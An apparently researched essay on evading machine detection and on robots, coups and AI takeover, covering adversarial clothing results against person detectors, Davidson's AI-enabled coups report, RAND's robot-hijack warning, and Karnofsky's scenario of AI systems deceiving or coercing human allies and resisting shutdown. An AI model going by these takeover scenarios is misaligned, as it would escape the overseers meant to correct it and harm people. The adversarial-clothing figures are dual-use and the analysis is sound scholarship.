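The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) developed the system for Squad X, a programme to make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, described the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to give it training data. On the seventh day they played a game against it, and any marine who touched the robot undetected won.

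The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, Business Insider reported. The system detected none of the eight marines who approached. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling loudly enough for others to hear, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Task & Purpose does not describe how the other three approached.

The story depends on one witness, Phil Root, a DARPA official who told it to Scharre. Later versions repeat Scharre's book. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* relied on an excerpt that a journalist had posted on Twitter. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) gives the distance as 300 yards. Either distance would take well over 100 somersaults, so the figure is probably rough.

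DARPA did test Squad X equipment with marines. It announced a week-long series of tests at Twentynine Palms, California, in *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018), and a later one at the same base in *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019). This makes Root's account more credible, but Task & Purpose gives no date or location that would match the game to either test.

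Eight successes out of eight is also a small sample. If the attempts were independent, a system that detected 31 per cent of such approaches would miss all eight about one time in 20. At least four of the marines moved in pairs, so the attempts were probably not all independent, which weakens the evidence further.

### Recorded but not recognised

A typical detector gives each part of an image a score, s, for how closely it resembles a person. It reports a person if

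s ≥ q

where q is a threshold that the designers choose. During training, the software adjusts its calculations until the people in the training images score high and the backgrounds score low. Any regularity that separates the two will do, such as an upright outline or the swing of a walking leg. A somersaulting marine has neither, so he may score below the threshold even when he is in plain view. Scharre calls this distributional shift, which means that the system meets data unlike the data it learned from.

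A heartbeat is undetectable from 64 kilometres away because the recording would contain practically no trace of the man. In the marines' test, by contrast, the sensor presumably recorded a large box moving towards it across a traffic circle, but the software had not learned to connect a moving box with a person.

Scharre's explanation is plausible but unproven. A proper test would also have had marines walk up normally on the seventh day to check that the system still detected them. Task & Purpose mentions no such comparison, so a fault or a badly chosen threshold could have contributed to the system's failure.

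The marines exploited the system's failure to detect that anyone was there. If one of them had dressed as a delivery driver, the system might have detected a person but failed to identify him as a marine. That disguise would help only against a machine or commander that treated delivery drivers differently from marines.

A machine can track someone without recognising them as a person. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The federal investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian.

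The software could classify something as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. It kept switching between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it treated her as a new object and lost her movement history, which it needed to predict her path. Travelling at 45 miles (72 kilometres) an hour, the car was about 110 metres away when it first detected her. It recognised a bicycle moving into its path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, when it was about 24 metres away and needed about 29 metres to stop, even with hard braking.

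Going unrecognised did not protect Herzberg, and it would not protect someone from an armed machine that attacked every moving object. A cardboard box might even draw the machine's fire.

### Clothing designed to mislead detectors

The marines used whatever they could find, whereas researchers have designed clothing to exploit the same weakness. A computer simulates a person wearing a pattern p and calculates the detector's score under many different conditions v, such as camera angles, lighting and postures. It then adjusts the pattern to make

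the average of s(p, v) over all v

as low as possible. The researchers print the result on fabric and measure the share of images in which the detector misses the wearer.

Early designs were usually flat patches that worked best from the front. Some later ones covered whole garments, but their success still depended heavily on the camera's position. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) retested four designs from 2021 to 2023 on simulated videos. The detector missed the wearer in 29 to 81 per cent of frames. With the camera 40 degrees above the horizontal, as a drone's might be, one camouflage-like design from 2023 worked in only 21 per cent of frames.

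Patches that lower a detector's confidence on a computer can also lose most of their effect when printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports tests of patches on objects rather than people. Digital patches cut one detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55, but with printed patches it was 0.88.

Newer clothing does much better. Zhou and colleagues made a shirt, trousers and hat and filmed them in 200 clips, indoors and outdoors. The detector they designed the pattern to fool missed the wearer in 86 per cent of frames, and four others missed between 63 and 84 per cent. The figure for whole clips matters more to someone hiding from a machine that watches continuously, and the wearer avoided detection for the whole clip in only 40 per cent of cases. When the wearer used a version optimised for single images, the detector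 missed 71 per cent of frames, but only 4 per cent of clips passed without a detection.

Patterned clothing can also work against thermal imagers. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), the thermal detector YOLOv9 missed people in special clothing 80 per cent of the time indoors and 77 per cent outdoors, compared with 7 and 8 per cent for people in ordinary clothes. In *AdvTiles* (2026), clothing with a computer-designed pattern succeeded against the detector more than 90 per cent of the time from most angles, while ordinary camouflage, designed to deceive human eyes, had almost no effect.

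Someone in hiding rarely knows which detector a machine uses. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found that patches designed for one family of detectors also worked on another. But the effect can be partial. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested simulated patterns on several YOLO detectors and found that the patterns reduced detection performance by about 0.37 on average, compared with plain reference patterns.

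The newest detectors in these tests, YOLOv9 and YOLOv11, date from 2024 and found most people who had not dressed to mislead them, so the results do not mean that current detectors are easy to evade in everyday clothes. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the marine test did not indicate what AI could do by 2023. A detector trained on a wide range of photographs would probably recognise a somersaulting marine, but it might not recognise two marines under a box.

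### Combining sensors

Using several sensors makes hiding harder because each detects something different. A printed pattern changes the colours in a camera image but hardly affects body heat. A screen that blocks heat may show up clearly on an ordinary camera. Radar waves would pass through the marines' cardboard box and reflect off the people inside. Metal can block radar, but a metal sheet in the open returns a strong echo.

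The benefit of adding a second or third sensor depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three sensors misses a person 20 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. If any one sensor can raise the alarm, the machine misses a person only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³), but gives a false alarm in 5.9 per cent of empty scenes (1 − 0.98³). If all three must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the machine misses 49 per cent of people (1 − 0.8³).

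The independence assumption fails when someone designs clothing to mislead two sensors at once. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) combined printed colours with patches of metal film, which gives off less heat than cloth. They tested the clothing on five volunteers, indoors and outdoors, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from every angle. The table shows how often each detector missed the volunteers, based on 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images.

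| Detector | Ordinary clothing | Older patch | New clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines the two images at the start | 15.2% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Combines features found in each image | 19.6% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Combines the two final results | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| YOLOv11, visible light only | 9.4% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv11, thermal only | 11.6% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

The detectors that combined the images missed more people than either version of YOLOv11 did alone. The detectors also differed in design, and each faced clothing made to fool it, so combining the images may not explain the difference. Still, the result shows that adding a thermal image doesn't guarantee that a detector will find people wearing such clothing.

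A simpler arrangement would run both versions of YOLOv11 and raise the alarm if either found someone. If their errors were independent, people in ordinary clothes would evade both about 1 per cent of the time, and people in the new clothing about 39 per cent. If the errors coincided as much as possible, people in the new clothing would evade both 61 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues did not test radar, which would have given a searcher another chance of finding the wearer.

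The success rates may overstate how well the clothing hides someone. Zhu and colleagues counted a miss unless the detector drew a box that matched the person closely enough, measured as

area shared by the two boxes / total area they cover ≥ 0.5

where the second box marks the person's true position. A box around someone's legs might therefore count as a miss, although it would tell a searcher where to look. This can explain only part of the effect. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, lowering the required match from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced the clothing's success from 96 to 87 per cent.

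The tests also only covered distances of up to 15 metres, so they are better evidence about a ground robot in a courtyard than about a drone high overhead. From 100 metres up, each pixel of the drone camera described for Kherson would cover 3.5 centimetres, so fine details of a pattern would blur together.

Tests of production cars also give reason for caution about combined sensors. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, drove three 2023 models towards an adult-sized dummy at 25 miles (40 kilometres) an hour in the dark. The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 never slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The Subaru Forester avoided a collision in every run but one. All three cars had cameras and two also had radar, so at least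 one of the cars that never slowed had both.

Those strips help drivers recognise a pedestrian by showing how the limbs move. The institute did not know why two of the cars failed, though the study's author thought the moving strips had probably confused their sensors. IIHS's earlier test, *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, compared eight cars with different combinations of cameras and radar and found that no single type of technology did better in the dark. The Uber car had radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). These systems had to avoid needless braking as well as collisions, so a machine built to search for people could use a lower threshold for detecting them.

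### Improvisation and correction

The marines beat the system without a laboratory. It had been trained on six days of walking, which did not cover every way a person can move. People can keep inventing new approaches, but the system's owners can correct a known weakness once and copy the correction to every machine, so someone who hears that a cardboard box worked last month can't know whether it still does.

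Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested clothing designed to evade detectors, and defences against it, with two people turning in circles in front of a camera. Clothing designed for an ordinary detector evaded it in 96 per cent of images. Against a version of the detector trained on deliberately distorted images, that fell to 5 per cent. New clothing designed for the improved detector raised the rate to 77 per cent. Another set, designed to work against several detectors, evaded nine defended versions between 65 and 98 per cent of the time.

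The redesigned clothing evaded the improved detector, but the researchers could test their designs against it. An unarmed person in hiding has neither the software nor the time to print a new shirt. The clothing may also stand out to a human operator, who can overrule the software or not use it at all. Nets do not depend on what a machine recognises, and sturdy walls and closed doors can slow or stop some machines even after they have found someone.

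False alarms are the searcher's main difficulty. Suppose a drone checks 10,000 objects, of which 10 are people. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other objects will flag 9 people and about 100 other objects. Training it to flag moving boxes and trees would catch the marines' tricks but cause more false alarms. A police force would have to check every alarm, while an attacker who did not care whom he hurt might fire at every flagged object, and the false alarms would mainly waste his ammunition.

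The searcher can also come back, as police with a radar can. A person with a 40 per cent chance of staying undetected on one pass has about a 6 per cent chance over three independent passes. The marines knew where the robot was and lost nothing if it detected them. Someone hiding from an armed drone may have only the sound of its rotors as a warning, and failing to hear it once can be fatal.

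## Soldiers who refuse orders, and machines that could not

The marines' tricks protect people only while a machine fails to notice them. People who face human soldiers have another protection, even in plain view, because the soldiers may refuse to shoot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warned in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that military robots could take this protection away. Their argument about soldiers has three premises.

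1. Rulers need other people. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going.
2. Those people can refuse. Their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has limited what rulers can do.
3. Machines could do the same work without refusing. An army of AI-controlled robots could be "singularly loyal", meaning that it obeyed one person or a small group.

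If all three are true, a head of state could seize power without persuading anyone to help. Unarmed citizens would lose the protection of soldiers who might refuse orders, which never depended on the citizens' own strength. Strikes would also stop working if machines could replace the strikers, and the ruler could eventually replace his own allies.

A head of state could argue, without announcing any such plan, that robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief, and the threat of war could hurry his generals into agreeing. Tom Davidson, the report's lead author, said on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that programming robots this way might be legal in the United States. The report also describes plots by people outside the chain of command. A company executive could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, which they would pass on to the military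 systems they helped design, or someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take control of the robots. In each case a person controls the machines, unlike in scenarios where an AI system acts against all humans.

Davidson and colleagues assume AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy. They are most worried about robots that can fully replace soldiers, which the remotely operated robots in Ukraine could not do. They do not assume an army made up entirely of robots, because coups have succeeded with very small forces when others did not intervene. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson told AXRP that he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up".

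### Manila and Beijing

In February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines claimed victory in an election that many Filipinos believed he had stolen. On 22 February his defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy chief of the armed forces, Fidel Ramos, turned against him and took refuge in two military camps in Manila with a few hundred soldiers. Cardinal Jaime Sin, the city's Catholic archbishop, asked people over the radio to protect the rebels, and hundreds of thousands filled the avenue between the camps.

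The next day, marines in armoured vehicles drove towards the camps and met a crowd that knelt in front of them, prayed and offered them food. Their general threatened to open fire but eventually turned back. On 24 February, Colonel Braulio Balbas had artillery aimed at one of the camps and orders to fire. He stalled by telling his superiors that his men were still positioning the guns. Helicopter crews sent against the rebels landed in the camp and changed sides. On television that day, Marcos also told his chief of staff not to shoot at the crowd. He left the country on 25 February.

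The Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989 after weeks of protests. Crowds surrounded the first troop convoys, fed the soldiers and argued with them until they withdrew. General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead the 38th Group Army into the city, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The authorities replaced him, and his soldiers went in under other officers. On the night of 3 June, they and other units shot their way through crowds towards Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the number of civilians killed range from a few hundred to more than two thousand. Some residents attacked the troops with stones and petrol bombs and killed several soldiers, but many of the dead were unarmed.

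Balbas and the helicopter crews could join a rival command under a general they knew, and each defection made the next one safer. Xu had nobody to join, and China's leaders had brought in so many units that they could do without him. This fits the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument, as Davidson summarised it for AXRP, that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side because nobody wants a bloodbath among fellow soldiers. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. If Singh is right, a soldier's refusal depends both on his conscience and on what he expects other soldiers to do.

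Unarmed people cannot count on soldiers to refuse an order to use force against them, but the ruler's uncertainty about whether soldiers will obey gives people some protection because it may stop him from giving the order. Suppose he needs ten units and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decided independently, all ten would obey only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). In practice soldiers watch one another, so complete obedience and widespread refusal are both more likely than they would be if each unit decided independently. Ten units of identical robots would probably all respond to the order in the same way, and the ruler could find out how by running a simulation beforehand.

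### Nonviolent and violent campaigns

Two cases cannot show how often refusal matters. The best-known attempt to measure this more broadly began in 2006. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth expected to find that violence worked better than nonviolence, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019). Chenoweth and Maria Stephan spent two years collecting data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 whose aims included overthrowing a government or freeing a territory.

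Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) reported in *Why Civil Resistance Works* that 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. Among campaigns that faced a crackdown, nonviolent ones were six times more likely to succeed. Stephan and Chenoweth argued that armed campaigns involve fewer people and give the government an excuse to strike back, which makes its supporters less likely to desert it. A large and varied crowd is also more likely to include people who know someone in the police or army. Levine, summarising their later book of the same title, reports that 60 per cent of larger nonviolent campaigns led to defections in the security forces.

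Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that those defections made a nonviolent campaign about 46 times more likely to succeed. The figure makes most sense as a ratio of odds. If 20 per cent of campaigns without defections succeeded, their odds of success would be 1 to 4. With defections, the odds would be 46 times better, or 11.5 to 1, which is a 92 per cent chance of success.

That figure probably overstates how much the defections achieved. If soldiers join the side they expect to win, many will defect because the government is already losing. The defections would then be partly a result of the campaign's success, although they could still speed up the government's fall.

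Other criticisms concern how researchers choose and label the campaigns. A nonviolent movement that police crush in its first week may never become large enough to enter the data, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it is. Armed groups may also face harder opponents. Campaigns labelled "nonviolent" can include a good deal of fighting. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots were also associated with political liberalisation in undemocratic countries. The Philippine uprising usually counts as nonviolent, although the crowd was protecting armed mutineers. The web page for Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* lists an erratum from 2026, so anyone who needs exact figures from the book should check them against it.

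Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since the original study. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that they had succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8 per cent. Chenoweth thought that recent movements had been smaller and had relied too much on street demonstrations, and that governments had become better at monitoring and dividing them.

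The data support the claim that unarmed people benefit when soldiers change sides, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the success rates of unarmed movements fell while armies were still almost entirely human. Robots that could not refuse orders would therefore remove a protection that governments have already learned to weaken.

### The people behind the machines

Remotely operated robots still need operators and repair crews, who could also refuse orders. But while the crowd in Manila could kneel in front of the marines and hand them food, a crowd facing a robot cannot reach its operator. A ruler could also choose a few hundred operators for their loyalty much more easily than a whole army, and an autonomous weapon system would not need operators at all.

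Technicians could still refuse to charge or repair the robots, but their refusal would take effect slowly, and a coup can be over in a night. Refusal would matter more in the following months, when the new ruler had to keep the robots running across a whole country.

Suppliers can refuse as well. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used software to analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies continued the work. Davidson and colleagues recommend contracts that restrict how governments may use AI, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. Davidson also urged employees of AI companies to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle. Neither measure helps much if the government can buy from a less scrupulous supplier. A supplier's own executives may also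 be behind the plot, and if AI systems do most of the company's research, few employees may be able to notice.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson called the picture of robots replacing soldiers one for one "a simplification". He expects a real automated army to contain hundreds of AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. An AI company might find it very hard to make all these systems secretly loyal without military contractors noticing. This makes a hidden takeover by a company less likely, but it is less of an obstacle to a president who can openly demand obedience.

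Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, raises a more general objection in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He describes current AI as automated prediction, which is useful only when an organisation has good data and clear judgement about what to do with the results. Companies often have both, because laws, technical standards and settled routines make their work fairly orderly. War is much less orderly, and an enemy has every reason to feed the machines false data or act in ways their training did not cover.

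Lindsay draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could write reliable software for an attack whose details would be unknown until it happened, or test that software realistically beforehand. He thought military software became reliable only as people used and repaired it, and noted that programmers flew by helicopter to navy ships to fix theirs. Lindsay concludes that AI will make military organisations "more reliant on people, not less".

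This is a strong objection to robots winning a war by themselves, but a weaker one to their use against unarmed citizens. A government that wants to clear a square in its own capital has maps, cameras and identity records. The people there have no electronic warfare unit, and the order can be as crude as "remove everyone". Lindsay's conclusion also depends on how capable AI becomes. He dismissed artificial general intelligence as science fiction when ChatGPT was still fairly new, and rapid progress since has made that assumption less safe. The far more capable systems in the Forethought report could presumably do many of the repairs and make many of the judgements that Lindsay leaves to people. No existing system is publicly known to have maintained a robot force by itself.

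### Machines built to refuse

Engineers might also be able to build robots that refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend training military AI to obey the law and reject illegal orders. They also recommend that several independent groups first test it in a wide range of situations, including absurd ones. The threat of a court martial would not make such a robot comply. If it were well designed, plotters could not get it to join them by capturing a radio station.

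Manila and Beijing show why obedience to the law may not be enough. A robot that simply followed the law might have attacked the camps in Manila, because Marcos was the officially proclaimed president and Enrile and Ramos were mutineers. It might also have helped clear the streets of Beijing, where the government had declared martial law. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal act. Davidson conceded that even a nuanced rule about following the law might lock in too much. A ruler could also lie to the robots, which may know less than a soldier about what is happening around them.

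A simpler rule would have protected both crowds. The report tentatively suggests that AI weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so only human soldiers could act against an uprising. People would then keep whatever protection they get from soldiers' ability to refuse. It is also easier to test whether a weapon follows this rule than whether it obeys the law in general. A ruler might still claim that the crowd were foreign fighters, or have someone remove the rule from the software.

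Other safeguards in the report are meant to stop one person from gaining that much control. Junior officers could each command a small group of robots, so that a general would have to persuade the officers. Or orders to a large group could require approval from several people, and a court could veto unlawful orders. The army could buy robots from several manufacturers that used AI from different developers. Outside auditors could check the models, their training data and the code for hidden loyalties. Davidson suggested in the interview that one company's AI could control a robot and another's could shut it down. People could also have a remote off-switch that did not depend on the robot's AI.

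Putting junior officers in charge of the robots is the most promising of these measures, because someone could still refuse an order. It also makes an army slower, and a government that expects a war may decide that it cannot accept the delay. An off-switch could help a coup if the ruler controlled it, because he could disable robots that might defend the old government.

A coup may succeed even if most robots refuse to take part. Davidson thought 10 per cent of the machines could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing, and robots trained to stay out of any constitutional crisis would do nothing. People, or robots they commanded, would have to intervene to stop the coup, and those robots would need some way to tell who the usurper was.

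### Finding organisers before a crowd forms

Sensors are more useful to a government in the weeks before a large protest, when it wants to know who is organising it. On the day, anyone can see the crowd, so better sensors add little. To find the organisers, the government has to identify particular people and discover whom they talk to. Phone locations, messages, payment records and cameras that recognise faces are useful for this, while radar and thermal imagers hardly help.

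A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why a few early arrests might have a large effect. Imagine 100 people who all want to protest. The first will go out alone, the second will join once one other person is there, the third needs two others, and so on up to someone who needs 99. If nobody interferes, each person brings out the next until all 100 are in the street. If police arrest the first person the night before, nobody comes. If they arrest the second instead, the first protests alone. Real movements are less fragile because several people may be willing to start, but a government that knows who they are may need to arrest only a small fraction of the people who would otherwise protest.

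Early arrests also make it less likely that anyone in the security forces will refuse orders. A few officers who take one man from his home at night may believe he is an ordinary criminal, and there is no crowd to plead with them or for them to join. Even without robots, the government can weaken the protection that Manila's crowd had, because it never has to order soldiers to shoot at thousands of people.

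In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay calls the combination of censorship, surveillance and internal security a "sweet spot" for political uses of AI, because an authoritarian state's security services can collect data in a standard form and the people in charge largely agree on who is a threat. Davidson and colleagues add that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and that cheap AI labour could let them watch many more people and enforce minor laws selectively against opponents.

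Surveillance does not always prevent a crowd from forming. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the country's vast network of cameras. Many had gathered with little planning after a fatal fire in Urumqi, so there were few organisers to arrest beforehand. Police traced participants afterwards, partly through their phones, and the protests soon stopped. But the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, so the protesters may have got much of what they wanted.

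## An AI system in command of robots

Davidson and colleagues worried mainly about a human ruler with a robot army. An AI system could also command robots for purposes that no person had chosen, and those robots might not be military ones. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, warned that a single software update might be enough to put millions of civilian robots in the service of an attacker with advanced AI.

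### RAND's warning

New software can change what a robot does after it is sold, even though its body stays the same. Vermeer and colleagues think this will matter more as companies sell robots that can walk, handle objects and carry powerful computers, while AI developers try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI could do any intellectual task that a person can. An attacker with AGI could set a goal and leave each robot to work out how to achieve it in whatever building the robot was in, without having to plan the robot's movements.

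The attacker might be a criminal threatening one person, an organised group, a hostile state or an AGI acting for itself. In the worst case, many robots would attack infrastructure together. The paper gives the example of the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where about a million people live or work. An attack there could disrupt a third of US container shipping. Recovery might be slow if robots had already replaced many of the people who knew how to make repairs.

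The warning assumes that AGI exists, and Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when it will. It also assumes that robots capable of general physical work are common and that many of them share a flaw or a supplier. These robots would have to run the attacker's AI on their own computers or stay connected to it, and their owners would have to be slow to switch them off. Vermeer and colleagues give no probability for any of this, and they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

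Superior senses would add little to an attack using household robots. Such a robot is already in the room with its owners and may know their faces, so the attacker would have little need to detect, identify or reach them. An ordinary camera and moderate strength could be enough to hurt someone.

### Winning without bodies

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks AI systems could defeat humanity even if they had no bodies at first. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he sets aside why they would try. He assumes only that they can do whatever a person can do remotely, and that they cooperate with one another against people.

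His argument relies on numbers. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained it could afterwards run

N = C/(rt)

copies, where C is the number of calculations used in training, r is the number each copy needs per second, and t is the time they run. With illustrative values of 10³⁰ calculations for training and 10¹⁴ per second for each copy, N is about 320 million for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million, or 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

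Karnofsky argues that AI systems could guard against people switching those computers off by recruiting human allies, whom they could pay, deceive or threaten, and using property in the allies' names to house computers beyond the authorities' reach. From there the systems could build weapons and robots, or take control of existing machines. He therefore expects force to matter only after the AI systems have gained money, allies and a safe place to operate.

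The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the last stage hard to believe. A reply to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, evidently written by Lee, imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. The AI would still need a permit for a large factory, and the factory's workers would realise what they were building and report it. Building on a remote island would first require ports and an airfield. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but hardly the heavy equipment for a world war.

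This is a good objection to the idea of a secret robot army, but it is weaker if people build the robots openly for their own use, as Karnofsky expects. Nobody would then find the factories suspicious, and an AI system would need to take over existing robots, as in RAND's scenario.

### What an AI would need robots for

Whether an AI system needs robots also depends on what it is trying to do with people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online forum post, argues that an AI without robots could enslave humanity, or could kill everyone and itself. To rule a world without people, it would need robots to keep its electricity and computers running.

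Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could survive and grow without any human labour. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she considered this plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a later debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk, she puts the chance at more than half within ten years. Lee puts it at less than 10 per cent within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

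Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether humanoid robots lack good bodies or good brains. Cotra thinks the brains hold them back more, and AI software has been improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. A robot that could see through a wall would still need that kind of control to tighten a small screw behind it. Touch may therefore be the sense that matters most for maintaining a power station, and people still have a better sense of touch than robots.

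An AI that kept people alive to work for it could manage with less capable robots. Cotra suggested that people wearing cameras and earpieces could follow its instructions. Lee thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, although people could refuse, as soldiers sometimes do, and he hoped they would.

The fewer workers an AI needs, the less protection their refusal gives. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might only have to coerce or recruit a small group. Lee doubts that it would fall so far, because even highly automated jobs often leave a little work that only a person can do. If a mine in Chile needs someone for the last 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile. One per cent of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers would be 36 million people. But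 an AI economy could do without many of their jobs, since it would not need to produce food or clothing.

### How many robots exist

Most of the world's robots would be of little use for such work. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counts 5 million industrial robots, many of them arms fixed in one place. IFR also reported sales of nearly 20 million consumer robots in 2024, mostly for jobs such as cleaning floors and mowing lawns. Businesses bought almost 200,000 service robots that year, according to IFR's *service robots see global growth boom*. RAND's total of millions included drones and driverless vehicles, but a hijacked car, though it could kill someone, could not do manual work such as replacing a fuse.

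Humanoids are closer to what Cotra has in mind, and there are far fewer of them. The IFR counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many of those were used for research or to produce training data.

Sales of humanoid robots rose sharply in 2026, but the counts differ. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives the count from IDC, a market research company. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) gives Counterpoint Research's, and WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's. The highest count comes from the head of a Chinese industry body, cited by 廖 (2026) in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

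| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | over 97% |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | at least 86% |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 78% |
| Chinese industry body | over 40,000 from China alone | 97% |

Definitions may explain some of the difference. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, has objected to counting robots on wheels as humanoids, which its rival AgiBot does. It also gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use: 33.6 per cent for entertainment, 27 per cent for research and data, 19 per cent for guiding visitors, 12.8 per cent for manufacturing and 4.9 per cent for logistics. Smart Analytics Global reported that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent. The two breakdowns could be consistent if "commercial" includes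 entertainment and guiding, because the four categories other than research add up to 70.3 per cent. Robots that greet visitors at a theme park are poor evidence that robots could run a mine.

Humanoid robot shipments are still growing in the newest figures. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Most of the growth came from services and guiding, while factory and warehouse work was still in trials.

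Suppose an AI needed 30 million humanoids to replace the people it depends on. If manufacturers made 50,000 in 2026, about what Counterpoint expects, and doubled production every year, the cumulative total would pass 30 million in 2035. That year's output would be 25.6 million, well below the roughly 90 million motor vehicles the world makes annually. The calculation fits Cotra's forecast of about ten years, but it assumes nine doublings in a row and robots good enough to do the work.

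### Wear, electricity and chips

Lee's main objection to such extrapolation is that robots break. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is of little use, however many the factory can make. In the example above, a two-year lifespan would barely delay the date, because production would be growing so fast that most robots would be new. About 38 million would still be working at the end of 2035. If robots lasted a week and nobody repaired them, only about half a million would be working then.

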